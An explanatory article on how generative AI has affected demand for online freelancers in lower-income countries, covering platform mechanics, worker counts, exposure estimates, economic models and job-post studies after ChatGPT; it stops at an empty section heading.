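# Generative AI and online freelancers in lower-income countries

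## How online freelance platforms work and who depends on them

Online labour platforms are websites where clients hire freelancers for work delivered over the internet. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are the best known. Clients range from large companies to individuals with side projects, and the work includes data entry, translation, logo design and software development. Many of the freelancers live in lower-income countries, meaning those below the World Bank's high-income line, while most of the money comes from clients in rich countries. Since 2022, clients have also been able to use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which produce text, code or images on request. Economists have tried to measure the effect on freelancers mostly by using platform records, which are hard to interpret without knowing how the platforms work.

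### One job, from post to payment

Suppose the owner of a small shop in Ohio wants a broken order form on her website fixed. She posts a job on Freelancer.com with a short description, tags for the required skills and a budget of $30 to $250, the most common range on the site. She offers a fixed price. Between 2021 and 2024, clients on the site offered fixed prices 2.7 times as often as hourly rates. A programmer in Lahore searches by skill and budget and finds her post near the top because the site lists the newest first. He writes a proposal of about ninety words and bids $100.

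Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used Freelancer.com's internal records to study a sample of small coding jobs. The average post drew 29 applications before ChatGPT appeared and 63 afterwards. The platform's algorithm ranks applications mostly by each freelancer's reputation and past performance on the site, not by the bid or the text. The shop owner then sees each applicant's bid, proposal, rating, reviews, completion rate and country. She can message applicants, hire one, or hire nobody. If she chooses the programmer in Lahore, he has 46 hours to accept, which creates a contract. She pays through the platform, in instalments if the job has stages, and afterwards they rate each other.

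Clients and freelancers both pay for the service. According to Upwork's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, the company has taken between 0% and 15% of the freelancer's earnings on new contracts since May 2025, depending on supply and demand for that kind of work. It normally charges the client 5% on top. On a $100 job, the client would pay $105 and the freelancer would keep between $85 and $100. The freelancer would also have spent "Connects", the tokens Upwork requires for bidding.

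Clients consider more than price when they hire. In Galdin and Silbert's sample from before ChatGPT, the lowest bidder got the job less than a quarter of the time. Ratings matter a great deal, and newcomers have none. *Digital Labor Markets and Global Talent Flows* (Horton, Kerr and Stanton, 2017) describes an experiment in which the economist Amanda Pallais hired randomly chosen novices and left them honest feedback. Later clients were much more likely to hire these novices than the ones she had not hired.

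Not every job post leads to paid work, either. Clients posted 1.1 million jobs on Freelancer.com in the 2024 fiscal year and paid a little over $130 million, with an average of $334 for a completed job. If those figures are measured on the same basis, about one post in three led to paid work. Studies that count posts can therefore get different results from studies that count contracts, even if both are correct.

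### How many people, and where

Nobody knows how many people do this work. The most widely used figure is 154 to 435 million online gig workers, from the World Bank report *Working Without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023). The report estimated the number in two ways. Both include microwork, or tasks that take seconds or minutes, such as tagging images or filling in surveys, so neither end of the range counts only freelancers.

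For the lower figure, their team identified 545 platforms and collected the number of registered workers for about 60% of them. They estimated the numbers for the rest using a statistical model based mainly on website traffic. Because workers in their surveys used 1.83 platforms on average, they divided the total by 1.83 to get 154 million people. Many of those people had registered but never worked. The study puts the number of active workers at 52 million in one place and 60 million in another.

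The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries. It reached internet users who had mistyped an address or landed on a dead website, and asked whether they had done any short online task or job through a website or app in the past year. Of the 7,015 people who finished the survey, 956 were online gig workers. The team scaled the results up to each country's internet users, used web traffic to extend the estimate to neighbouring countries, and added 22 million for North America.

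The range is wide mainly because the lower end counts account holders, while the upper end counts anyone who did at least one paid online task in twelve months. China widens it further, because the first method captured little of the Chinese market. Without China, the survey total drops to 283 million. The upper end is also less reliable. When Datta and Chen compared their results for Vietnam and the Philippines with estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force survey, their numbers for people who rely mainly on gig work came within about 20%, but their totals were more than four times as high. Others still use the 435 million figure on its own, including Natarajan, Barua and colleagues in *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*.

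*How Many Online Workers are there in the World* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that there were 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million of these had ever obtained work, and only 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. These narrower counts are more useful than the number of profiles for judging how many people could lose a meaningful income.

All these estimates are getting old. The World Bank survey ran from June to August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, yet UNDP's *Harnessing the Gig Economy* (2025) and Stephany's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) still rely on the same range. The main public source that might have replaced it was the Online Labour Observatory's *Online Labour Index*, but its researchers stopped collecting data in summer 2024. The index tracked the five largest English-language platforms,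 which had at least 70% of the market by traffic, and six platforms in Spanish and Russian.

Where online freelancers live is better known than how many there are. Workers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) carried out more than half of all projects in the data used in *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021), while most demand came from cities in North America, western Europe and Australia. UNDP puts the number of online freelancers in Bangladesh alone at over 650,000. Horton and colleagues found that, up to 2015, only four countries were among both the twenty largest buyers of work from abroad on Upwork and the twenty largest sellers. The United States was the only major country that hired many of its own freelancers.

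Upwork's recent accounts give a rough idea of how much of the trade still crosses borders. Gross services volume, the company's measure of the money passing through its platform, was $4.0 billion in 2025. US clients generated 71% of it and US freelancers 25%. India and the Philippines were the next largest freelancer countries. Even if US freelancers had worked only for US clients, 46% of the money would have gone from US clients to freelancers abroad, so the cross-border share must be at least that. Some of that money, though, went to freelancers in other rich countries.

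The share of contracts that go abroad varies with the type of work. A column on the economics site VoxEU reported that US clients gave 30% of their grant-writing contracts to people abroad and were about three times as likely to send interior design overseas. Some clients are in poorer countries themselves. India is among the most common countries for both clients and freelancers on Freelancer.com, and in Datta and Chen's survey of firms, companies in poorer countries were more likely than those in richer ones to report that their use of gig workers was growing.

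### Why the work matters in lower-income countries

Although anyone can bid on most jobs, pay depends heavily on where the worker lives. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, found that a worker's country accounts for almost a third of the variation in remote wages on a large platform, and that wages tend to be higher where income per person is higher. This difference in pay for similar work between rich and poorer countries, called the labour cost gap, makes hiring abroad worthwhile. It is also an opportunity for freelancers, because a foreign client can pay well below the rate in Ohio and still pay far above the rate in Jakarta. One Indonesian freelancer told Natarajan and colleagues that domestic clients paid $200 to $300, while international clients might pay $600 to $900 for a similar task. This is one person's account, but the direction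 of the difference fits the wage data.

Local alternatives to online freelancing are often poor. Informal work, which labour law and social insurance don't cover, made up 88% of employment in India in 2024 and 59% in Indonesia in early 2025. Formal employment in India grew by only 10% between 1988 and 2022. Most online gig workers are under 30, and most have intermediate or high skills. In a richer country, they might expect an office job with a contract. Through a platform, they can find foreign clients without needing an employer's reference or a visa.

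Online gig work offers little protection. Workers typically have no unemployment insurance, and about half of those in Datta and Chen's survey had no pension, a share that reached 75% in Nigeria. In Indonesia, only 34% had emergency savings. Most workers around them lack such protection too, but without it, a fall in orders quickly affects their households.

Freelancers vary widely in how much they depend on income from online work. Only one in three respondents to the same survey did online work as their main occupation, and just over half of respondents outside high-income countries worked less than ten hours a week. Losing a client is much more serious for someone who supports a family on translation than for a student earning pocket money, but a headcount doesn't distinguish between them.

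Before generative AI arrived, most people who wanted work on these platforms got none, and a client who found one freelancer too expensive had dozens of others to choose from. According to Kässi and colleagues, registered accounts grew much faster after 2015 than completed work did. In Galdin and Silbert's sample from before ChatGPT, 71% of applicants had never won a job on the platform.

### Exposure, substitution and complementarity

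AI exposure is a score for how much of the work in a job or skill AI could technically do or speed up. A high score does not mean that any client has stopped hiring, and it does not indicate whether AI will help freelancers or replace them.

Substitution means that AI does work a freelancer would have been paid for, as when the shop owner in Ohio asks ChatGPT for her product descriptions instead of posting the job. Complementarity means that AI raises the value of a freelancer's work or the demand for it. For example, the same owner may want a chatbot for her site and need a programmer to build it. One tool can have both effects in the same trade. A copywriter benefits from drafting faster with ChatGPT until her clients discover they can use it to produce the drafts themselves.

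Researchers therefore have to decide how to classify skills, and their results depend heavily on those decisions. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) grouped more than 3 million job posts into 116 clusters of skills. They had the language model GPT-4o label each cluster and changed the labels they disagreed with. The final labels identified 12 clusters that AI could substitute for, 59 that it could complement and 45 that it left unaffected. These labels are predictions about the work that can only be tested against later changes in demand.

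### Measuring the effect with difference-in-differences

Demand for freelancers also changes with the economy, the season and the platforms' own rules, so comparing demand before and after ChatGPT is not enough to measure its effect. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

| Job posts per month | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
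| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing (affected) | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Video editing (comparison) | 2,000 | 2,200 | +10% |
| Writing, had it followed video editing | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

Writing posts fell by 10%, from 1,000 to 900. If they had grown at the same rate as video editing posts, there would have been 1,100. The actual number is 18% lower, which is the method's estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

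The estimate depends on the third row, which nobody can observe. The parallel-trends assumption is that the two groups would have followed the same trend if ChatGPT had never appeared. Researchers can check whether they did in the months before its release. A good match is reassuring, but it cannot rule out some other event in late 2022 that hit writing harder, such as a cut in marketing budgets. ChatGPT can also affect the comparison group. If clients spend what they save on writing on video instead, video job posts rise and the estimated loss is too large. If writers retrain as video editors and drive down pay there, a study of pay will underestimate the loss.

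The method can also show a relative fall when the number of jobs hasn't dropped. If writing posts in the example had stayed at exactly 1,000, it would still show a fall of 9%. The difference between the relative and absolute change can be large in practice. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts in their substitutable clusters fell by 7%, but by 25% relative to the unaffected clusters, which is consistent with posts in the unaffected clusters growing by roughly a quarter. The 25% figure is the better estimate of ChatGPT's effect if the assumption holds, though the 7% is closer to what a freelancer looking for work would have noticed.

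The "before" and "after" in these studies turn on a handful of releases:

- **DALL-E 2**, OpenAI's image generator: announced on 6 April 2022, open to everyone from 28 September 2022
- **Midjourney**, an image generator: open beta from 12 July 2022
- **Stable Diffusion**, an image generator that anyone could download: 22 August 2022
- **ChatGPT**, OpenAI's chatbot: 30 November 2022
- **GPT-4**, a stronger model behind the paid version of ChatGPT: 14 March 2023

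The image generators were released so close together that a study can rarely separate their effects, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. A tool's release may also come well before most clients used it. Newer systems have long since surpassed all five, so an estimate based on these release dates measures only the effects of early tools.

### What platform records leave out

Platforms record clicks, bids and payments in far more detail than any labour force survey. Stephany points out that technological change appears early on these platforms because clients buy task by task, without long contracts or unions to slow the adjustment. However, the records cover only activity on the site. Natarajan and colleagues observed that freelancers also find projects through past clients and social networks. When a client and a freelancer who met on Upwork continue by email and bank transfer,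 the platform records a loss of business even though the work continues.

Closed accounts bias the data in the other direction. A study that follows active freelancers misses those who give up, and if the lowest earners leave first, average earnings among the rest can rise while the group as a whole gets poorer. A platform also can't tell whether someone whose payments stop has found a salaried job, has moved to a rival site or has no income. Companies can also limit what researchers publish. Galdin and Silbert's agreement with Freelancer.com, for example, lets them publish hiring rates only relative to the rate before ChatGPT.

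Several people may also work through one account. Datta and Chen estimate an average of 1.19 workers per account, because established freelancers pass tasks to others who lack the ratings to win jobs under their own names. When orders decline, the data record the fall in the account holder's earnings but not the subcontractor's lost income.

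## What economic theory and exposure estimates predict

Lower prices should help freelancers in lower-income countries lose less work to AI than their competitors in rich countries, for some jobs but not all. A writer who charges $30 for an article seems harder for AI to undercut than one who charges $120, but the freelancer's price is only part of what a client pays.

### The client's choice

A client who could either hire someone or do the job herself with AI will hire if:

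*freelancer's price + cost of finding and managing the freelancer < AI fee + client's own time spent prompting and checking*

The shop owner in Ohio from the earlier example might value her time at $40 an hour and pay $20 a month for an AI subscription. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Labor Markets in Developing Countries* (Cruces, Amarante and Lotitto, 2024) puts a basic licence at $20 to $30 a month. She needs an article for her website and, separately, a new online shop with payments and stock control. The numbers below are invented, although $2,200 is close to the average price that *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) reports for web development jobs on a large platform.

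| | Article | Online shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price, freelancer in a lower-income country | $30 | $2,200 |
| Price, US freelancer | $120 | $6,600 |
| Finding and managing either one | $40 (1 hour) | $400 (10 hours) |
| Total, freelancer in a lower-income country | $70 | $2,600 |
| Total, US freelancer | $160 | $7,000 |
| AI fee | $1 | $20 |
| Prompting and checking | $20 (30 minutes) | $4,000 (100 hours) |
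| Total, AI | $21 | $4,020 |

The fee for the article is only $1 because she uses the subscription for about twenty tasks a month.

For the article, AI is cheaper than either writer. The writer in the lower-income country would lose the job to AI even if he worked for free, because reading applications, explaining the job and going over the draft would still cost the client $40, more than using AI would. His low price would make the difference only if the client needed between about one and three-quarter hours and four hours to get a usable article out of the AI, because AI would then cost less than the US writer but more than he does.

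The online shop falls within the equivalent range, which runs from about 65 to 175 hours of the client's time. At 100 hours, using AI costs the client less than hiring the US developer but more than hiring the one abroad. As AI improves, the client needs fewer hours. At 60 hours, the developer abroad would have to charge less than $2,020 to keep the job, and at ten hours less than $20. A low price therefore delays the loss of large jobs to AI, for a period that depends on how fast AI improves, but it may never have made a difference on small jobs.

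The comparison changes if the shop owner already has a writer she trusts. If sending him a brief and reading the result takes ten minutes, the cost of managing him drops to about $7, and he could beat AI by charging less than $14. Newcomers don't have this advantage, and finding them may have become more expensive, since the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew more than twice as many applications after ChatGPT's release as before. A client who values an hour of their time at $5 would spend $520 building the online shop with AI, against $2,250 for the developer abroad, so clients in poorer countries may have more reason to do long jobs themselves. The table also assumes that AI and freelancers produce equally good results. If a faulty payment page would cost the owner $3,000 in sales, the difference in risk between AI and the developer could outweigh all the other costs.

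### When freelancers use AI themselves

Freelancers can also use AI to produce more. In experiments collected in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, people with AI took 40% less time on simple writing tasks and 56% less on a programming task. Gains across all the studies range from about 6% to 88%, but the 88% figure comes from a survey that asked developers how productive they felt.

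When AI speeds up freelancers' work and competition lowers their prices, their total earnings rise only if clients buy enough extra work to make up for the lower prices. For example, 50 writers who each sell 20 articles a month at $30 earn $30,000 between them. If AI halves the time an article takes and competition pushes the price down to $15, clients have to buy 2,000 articles instead of 1,000 to keep that total the same. If they buy 1,500, the total falls to $22,500 and the average writer earns $450 instead of $600. If they buy 2,600, the total rises to $39,000.

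The price elasticity of demand measures how much the quantity clients buy changes when the price changes. Total earnings rise only if that quantity grows by a larger factor than the price falls. That seems more likely for software than for product descriptions. A shop with 40 products needs 40 descriptions, however cheap they are, whereas many small firms that have never commissioned software might do so at half the price.

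The average freelancer can earn less even when total earnings rise. If easier work attracts 30 more writers, the $39,000 is split among 80 people, an average of $488 each. This is a real possibility on platforms where most registered workers were already failing to find jobs. Prices could fall further if clients come to see AI-assisted writers as interchangeable (commoditisation).

If clients buy 1,500 articles, each writer works a quarter fewer hours for the same hourly pay. A writer with other clients waiting can sell the freed hours, but one whose alternative is badly paid informal work gains much less from them.

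### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues put both forces into one model. In it, *n* freelancers offer the same service, and each decides how many jobs to take on. The more jobs they offer between them, the lower the price, a set-up known as Cournot competition. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, where *a* runs from 0 to 1, and this affects both sides of the market:

- A job that would cost the freelancer *c* without AI, mainly in time, costs (1 − *a*)*c* with it.
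- Clients pay a price *p* = *S*(*a*) − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total number of jobs and *b* sets how quickly the price drops as *Q* grows. *S*(*a*) is the market potential, and it shrinks as AI improves because more clients do the work without a freelancer.

Solving the model gives the number of jobs that each freelancer does:

*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

Each freelancer's profit is *bq*², so it rises and falls with the number of jobs. As AI improves, freelancers' costs fall at the rate *c* and demand for their work falls at the rate −*S*′(*a*). Qiao and colleagues assume that demand falls more slowly than costs at first, then faster as clients learn from one another and software companies build specialised tools. Better AI therefore increases freelancers' jobs and profit up to the inflection point *a*\*, where *S*′(*a*\*) + *c* = 0, and reduces both after that.

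For example, with nine freelancers, *c* = $40, *b* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*², the inflection point is at 40%.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs each | Earnings each | Profit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $40 | $46 | 6.0 | $276 | $36 |
| 40% | $24 | $31 | 6.8 | $209 | $46 |
| 80% | $8 | $14 | 6.0 | $84 | $36 |
| 100% | $0 | $5 | 5.0 | $25 | $25 |

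Jobs and profit peak at 40%, as predicted, but by then earnings have fallen by a quarter. Profit rises only because the freelancer spends less time on each job, which is counted in the model as money saved. A freelancer in this example who can't find a use for the spare hours is therefore worse off throughout. In the model, earnings always fall after the inflection point but don't always rise before it. With a higher *c*, they would have risen at first here too.

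The model also doesn't directly compare rich and poor countries, because all its freelancers have the same costs. If *c* were $20 for everyone in the example, the inflection point would come at 20% instead of 40%, because AI would save freelancers less money while clients left just as fast. That would hurt freelancers in lower-income countries, who tend to have lower costs. However, the client's calculation above suggests that clients would leave these freelancers more slowly, since replacing a cheap freelancer saves less. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of work.

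Another weakness of this model is that AI can only reduce demand. The model omits work that AI creates, such as building chatbots for clients. With enough of this work, there may not be a single turning point.

Qiao and colleagues built the model to explain why translators lost work after ChatGPT while web developers gained it. They then tested it on 13 kinds of freelance work, estimating the effects of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's releases separately. No kind of work went from losses to gains, which fits the model. Four went from gains to losses, but the evidence for the losses after GPT-4 is weak because, for the number of jobs, two of the estimates are only marginally significant and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. The researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate where the inflection point lies for any occupation, so the model suggests that web developers' gains may not last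 but can't be used to predict when they will end.

### Will clients hire more or less abroad?

AI can shrink the labour cost gap even if it helps everyone equally. Suppose a US writer charges $120 for an article and a writer in Kenya charges $30, but hiring in Kenya costs the client an extra $50 in misunderstandings and awkward hours. The client saves $90 on the price, so hiring in Kenya is worth it. Then AI halves the time both writers need, and both halve their prices. The saving is now $45, which no longer covers the extra $50, so the client hires the US writer.

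AI could also reduce the extra cost. If it translates messages, improves the Kenyan writer's English and helps the client write a clearer brief, the extra cost might fall from $50 to $20. Hiring in Kenya would then save the client money again, despite the smaller gap. Most of the disagreement about AI and offshoring is over whether the gap or the extra cost will fall faster.

In *From predictions to practice*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber warn that poorer countries could lose their advantage in labour-intensive industries to automation and reshoring. They put AI adoption in middle-income countries at a quarter of the level in high-income ones. This gap makes the problem worse than in the example, where both writers used AI. If only the US writer used it, she would charge $60 and the writer abroad $30, so the client would save just $30 by hiring abroad. The World Bank gives a more general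 reason to expect a shift towards rich countries. AI takes a lot of capital to produce and replaces labour, so it favours economies with plenty of capital.

Generative AI could increase hiring abroad by making it easier to work with people in other countries. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) makes this argument about companies that employ engineers in India. Language models make it easier to communicate across languages and coordinate distant teams, so companies have more reason to hire offshore engineers, whose wages are much lower. Good machine translation could have the same effect in many other services. Cross-border trade in digital services has grown quickly, which is consistent with this argument, but the World Bank notes that nobody has yet shown that AI caused the growth.

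The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs argue that AI's effect on the offshoring of knowledge work depends on how capable the AI is. Traditionally, rich countries have specialised in solving complex problems and poorer ones in routine knowledge work, such as call-centre work. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains that AI with only basic knowledge could do routine work in an emerging economy and free its most skilled people for harder work. The country might even begin to export problem-solving. More advanced AI would have the opposite effect, because it would add problem solvers in rich countries, where most of the data centres are, and so increase demand there for routine work from abroad.

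On this theory, an experienced software architect in Nairobi has most to gain from basic AI, and a data-entry worker in the same city from advanced AI. The second prediction is harder to accept because it assumes that people can still do some routine work more cheaply than AI, which is doubtful for product descriptions or simple translations when AI subscriptions are $20 a month. Ide and Talamàs see a risk that once AI can carry out long tasks on its own, it may replace the least knowledgeable workers, or leave them working for the weakest managers because the best ones use AI instead.

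Existing studies don't settle how AI affects service offshoring. The World Bank cites some that find AI increased it, some that find no measurable effect and some that find a decline, including Betai and Chen's study of an online platform.

### What the exposure estimates measure

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much of each country's work AI could affect. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), is the most detailed attempt for lower-income countries. It starts with an index that scores occupations by how feasibly generative AI could automate their tasks. The index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI modelling.

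Gmyrek and colleagues consider both an occupation's average score and how much the scores vary across its tasks. If AI could do some of the tasks well and others badly, a person will probably keep the job and use AI for part of it. Gmyrek and colleagues treat such occupations as candidates for augmentation, which is close to complementarity as defined earlier. If AI could do nearly all the tasks, they treat the occupation as at risk of automation. They combine the scores with employment data from 135 countries, which have about two-thirds of the world's workers. Where a country's data lack detail, they use scores from similar countries.

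By one estimate, generative AI could affect about 32% of jobs in high-income countries and about 15% in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from automation. In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men work in occupations at risk of it, compared with under 3% of either in low-income countries. The potential for augmentation is spread more evenly across countries. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) similarly puts the share of jobs at risk of automation at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones.

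The figure for lower-middle-income countries is more relevant to online freelancing than the low-income figure, because India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Kenya are all lower-middle-income. In an earlier ILO model, estimated exposure was 20% in that group, compared with 11% in low-income countries.

Gmyrek and colleagues factored internet access into exposure estimates for 49 countries, using survey answers for most and a statistical model for the rest. Of the 442 million jobs there that AI could augment, 67 million belong to people without internet access. The share without access is much larger in the poorest countries. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, for example, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau are, which means few of them could use AI to manage stock or deal with customers.

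Workers at risk of automation have better internet access. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% work in at-risk occupations, and 72% of those workers have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that internet connections in poorer countries are often good enough for AI to displace some workers but not for others to benefit, so the harm may come before the gains.

This warning is plausible, but home internet access is an indirect measure. An employer can replace a clerk with AI whether or not the clerk has internet at home. Access mainly shows that the job probably already involves digital work.

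Exposure scores also go out of date as AI improves. LIRNEasia (2026), a policy research organisation, cites a study in which language models available in late 2022 could affect about 50% of a customer service worker's tasks. Two years later, the figure for the same job was about 80%.

### Why national averages understate freelancers' exposure

Farmers, drivers and market traders make up much of the workforce in poorer countries, and AI can do little of their work. A national average of exposure to AI mostly reflects people like them, who don't work on computers, because freelancers who sell writing or code are a small group. If two workers in every hundred freelanced online and AI could do everything they do, they would add only two percentage points to the national figure.

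Graduates are a better comparison for online freelancers, and the gap between countries is much smaller among them. Gmyrek and colleagues find that AI could affect the jobs of 32.5% of graduates in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. Even these figures are probably too low for online freelancers, because they include nurses, teachers and others who have to work in person, while all work sold on Upwork is delivered online.

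One of the paper's corrections would also mislead if applied to freelancers. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues show that people in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries. For example, an accounts clerk in Ghana may spend more of the day handling paper. The researchers therefore argue that standard scores overstate AI's effect in poorer countries, and their adjusted scores for Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka are much lower. But a Ghanaian freelancer who keeps the books for a firm in Texas does the work that firm needs, so her tasks resemble those of a Texan bookkeeper.

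Freelancers are already online, so poor internet access does not shield them from displacement, and in most cases it does not stop them from using AI. Cost can still be an obstacle. A part-time freelancer who works 40 hours a month at $6 an hour would spend 8% to 13% of her earnings on a $20 to $30 subscription. The same subscription would take a much smaller share of a full-time US freelancer's earnings.

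National figures are also based on the jobs in a country and leave out where its income comes from. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) adds remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed than average, but remittances from Russia, whose economy is highly exposed, are equivalent to 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, and including them moves the country above the average. Freelance income also crosses borders. If a translator in Dhaka works only for American clients, her orders depend on how quickly those clients adopt AI, and slow adoption in Bangladesh does little to protect her.

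Job adverts in South Asia offer some support for this argument. The World Bank found that adverts fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release, with larger declines at globally connected firms than at local ones. The data cover conventional employers, not freelancers. Multinationals can move work between countries more easily than local firms, and they adopt AI sooner, so the figures don't show whether the lost work went to AI or to staff elsewhere.

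## What job posts show about demand after ChatGPT and image generators

In the first year after ChatGPT's release, clients posted far fewer writing jobs than the trend in other work would have suggested. They also posted fewer coding jobs, though the size of that fall is less certain. The evidence on image work is weaker than the published estimates suggest. Job posts are useful for detecting changes in demand because clients write them before any freelancer bids, but they are a poor guide to income because many never lead to a hire.

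### Three estimates of the early fall

Three research teams compared job posts for work that ChatGPT could plausibly do with posts for other work over the same months. All three found that the first group fell by between a fifth and a quarter relative to the second.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, used posts from a large global platform that they don't name. They used an algorithm to group the posts by skill tags that often appeared together. They expected ChatGPT to affect writing, engineering, and software, app and web development, and compared these with data entry, audio and video work, which they call "manual-intensive" jobs. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts in the affected groups had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison groups. The working paper behind the article, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), puts the fall at 30% for writing, 21%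 for software and 10% for engineering. In the main model, the engineering estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, left out image work and divided the remaining posts into 1,082 small markets by skill. They used an index of occupations to score how closely each market's skills match what language models can do, then compared markets with high and low scores. Teutloff and colleagues compared the clusters they had labelled substitutable with those labelled unaffected.

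| | Platform | Posts | Period | Comparison group | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed | 1.2 million | July 2021 to July 2023 | Data entry, audio and video | 21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, based in the US | Over 3 million | January 2021 to September 2023 | 45 unaffected clusters | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed | 1.6 million | September 2021 to August 2023 | About 160 low-scoring markets | 20% |

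Liu and colleagues' estimate of 22.1% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of 20%. Demirci and colleagues started with almost 1.4 million posts and kept only fixed-price jobs from clients in the 61 largest countries.

The three estimates agree closely, but they probably aren't all independent. Demirci and colleagues counted 2,712 different skill tags and Liu and colleagues counted 2,719 over nearly the same two years, which suggests that both teams used the same website. Teutloff and colleagues evidently used another one, because total demand there was growing, whereas posts in Demirci and colleagues' data fell in every group of work, including the comparison groups. The relative fall was about the same on the growing site and the shrinking one, which is reassuring. But a writer on the growing site had a better chance of finding another kind of work there.

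Teutloff and colleagues' figures imply that posts for substitutable work fell about 11% below their starting level, not the 7% they report. They subtracted the relative fall of 24% from the 17% growth in the unaffected clusters, but the two changes should be multiplied (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89).

Each study has a weak point. About 85% of the markets in Liu and colleagues' study count as affected, so the estimate depends on what happened in the remaining 15%. Teutloff and colleagues labelled their clusters in 2024, after other researchers had reported falls in writing and translation. They tried to consider only what language models could do in November 2022, but hindsight may have influenced which clusters they called substitutable. Demirci and colleagues had only three affected groups and three comparison groups, so one unusual group can change the result substantially.

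### Is data entry a fair comparison?

Data entry is the most doubtful of the three comparison groups, since ChatGPT can do some of this work. Demirci and colleagues chose it because it scored much lower than writing or coding on an exposure index. That index is based on a survey of online crowd workers, who judged which human abilities language models could match. But the researchers' own example of data entry is creating and editing Excel spreadsheets, and a client with 200 addresses in a messy document can ask ChatGPT to put them in a table.

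Data entry posts did fall. The working paper gives average posts per country and week for each group, before and after ChatGPT, on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, data entry dropped by about 21%, compared with 7% for audio and 7% for video. The same averages can be used to work out what the study would have found with different comparison groups:

| | Against all three groups | Against data entry only | Against audio and video only |
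| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | −10% | 0% | −16% |

If ChatGPT caused the drop in data entry, the last column is the most accurate and the published figures are too low, but the middle column is a better guide if clients were cutting back on all routine office work for some other reason. Video is also an imperfect comparison, because companies may have been moving their marketing from text to video anyway, which would exaggerate the losses in writing. Writing falls by more than a fifth in every column. The estimate for software more than doubles between the middle column and the last, so the early evidence on coding depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

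Demirci and colleagues supported their choice with a further test, which measured how often people searched Google for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing" and "ChatGPT data entry". Posts fell most in the kinds of work with the most searches, by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in searches. Searches for ChatGPT together with data entry, audio or video stayed close to zero. But the searches came from freelancers and students as well as clients, and someone with a messy spreadsheet might well search for "ChatGPT Excel" rather than "ChatGPT data entry".

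### The jobs clients stopped posting

Changes in demand differed widely within the broad category of writing. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that, relative to unaffected work, posts for "about us" pages fell by 59% and posts for property descriptions by 52%. Blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20%. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. Translation between western European languages fell by 23%, while Arabic and Hebrew held up better, which is consistent with language models working best in western European languages at the time.

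The estimates for individual clusters are rougher than the overall estimate. Some clusters were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, and among 71 estimates a few will look large by chance. Teutloff and colleagues advise readers to focus on the top and bottom of the ranking. The overall pattern is still believable, because the clusters that lost the most demand involve short, standard texts that clients can easily check.

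The length of the job mattered as well:

| Expected length of job | Substitutable posts relative to unaffected posts |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% |

Only the first of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. Short jobs made up about half of substitutable posts, so they account for most of the loss. The number of longer substitutable jobs hardly changed, and their share rose because there were fewer short ones, though Teutloff and colleagues describe this as a shift from short gigs to longer projects. This matches the earlier comparison of the article and the online shop, in which AI undercut freelancers on the small job first.

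Clients posting a job on this platform can say that they want an inexperienced freelancer at a low price. In the complementary clusters, which include most programming, the number of these novice posts rose by about 14%, while in unaffected work it grew by about a third over the same period. The decline in demand for novices that Teutloff and colleagues describe is a fall of about 15% relative to unaffected work. Novice posts were also under a tenth of the total in the complementary clusters, so the estimate comes from a small part of the data.

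### More bids for each job

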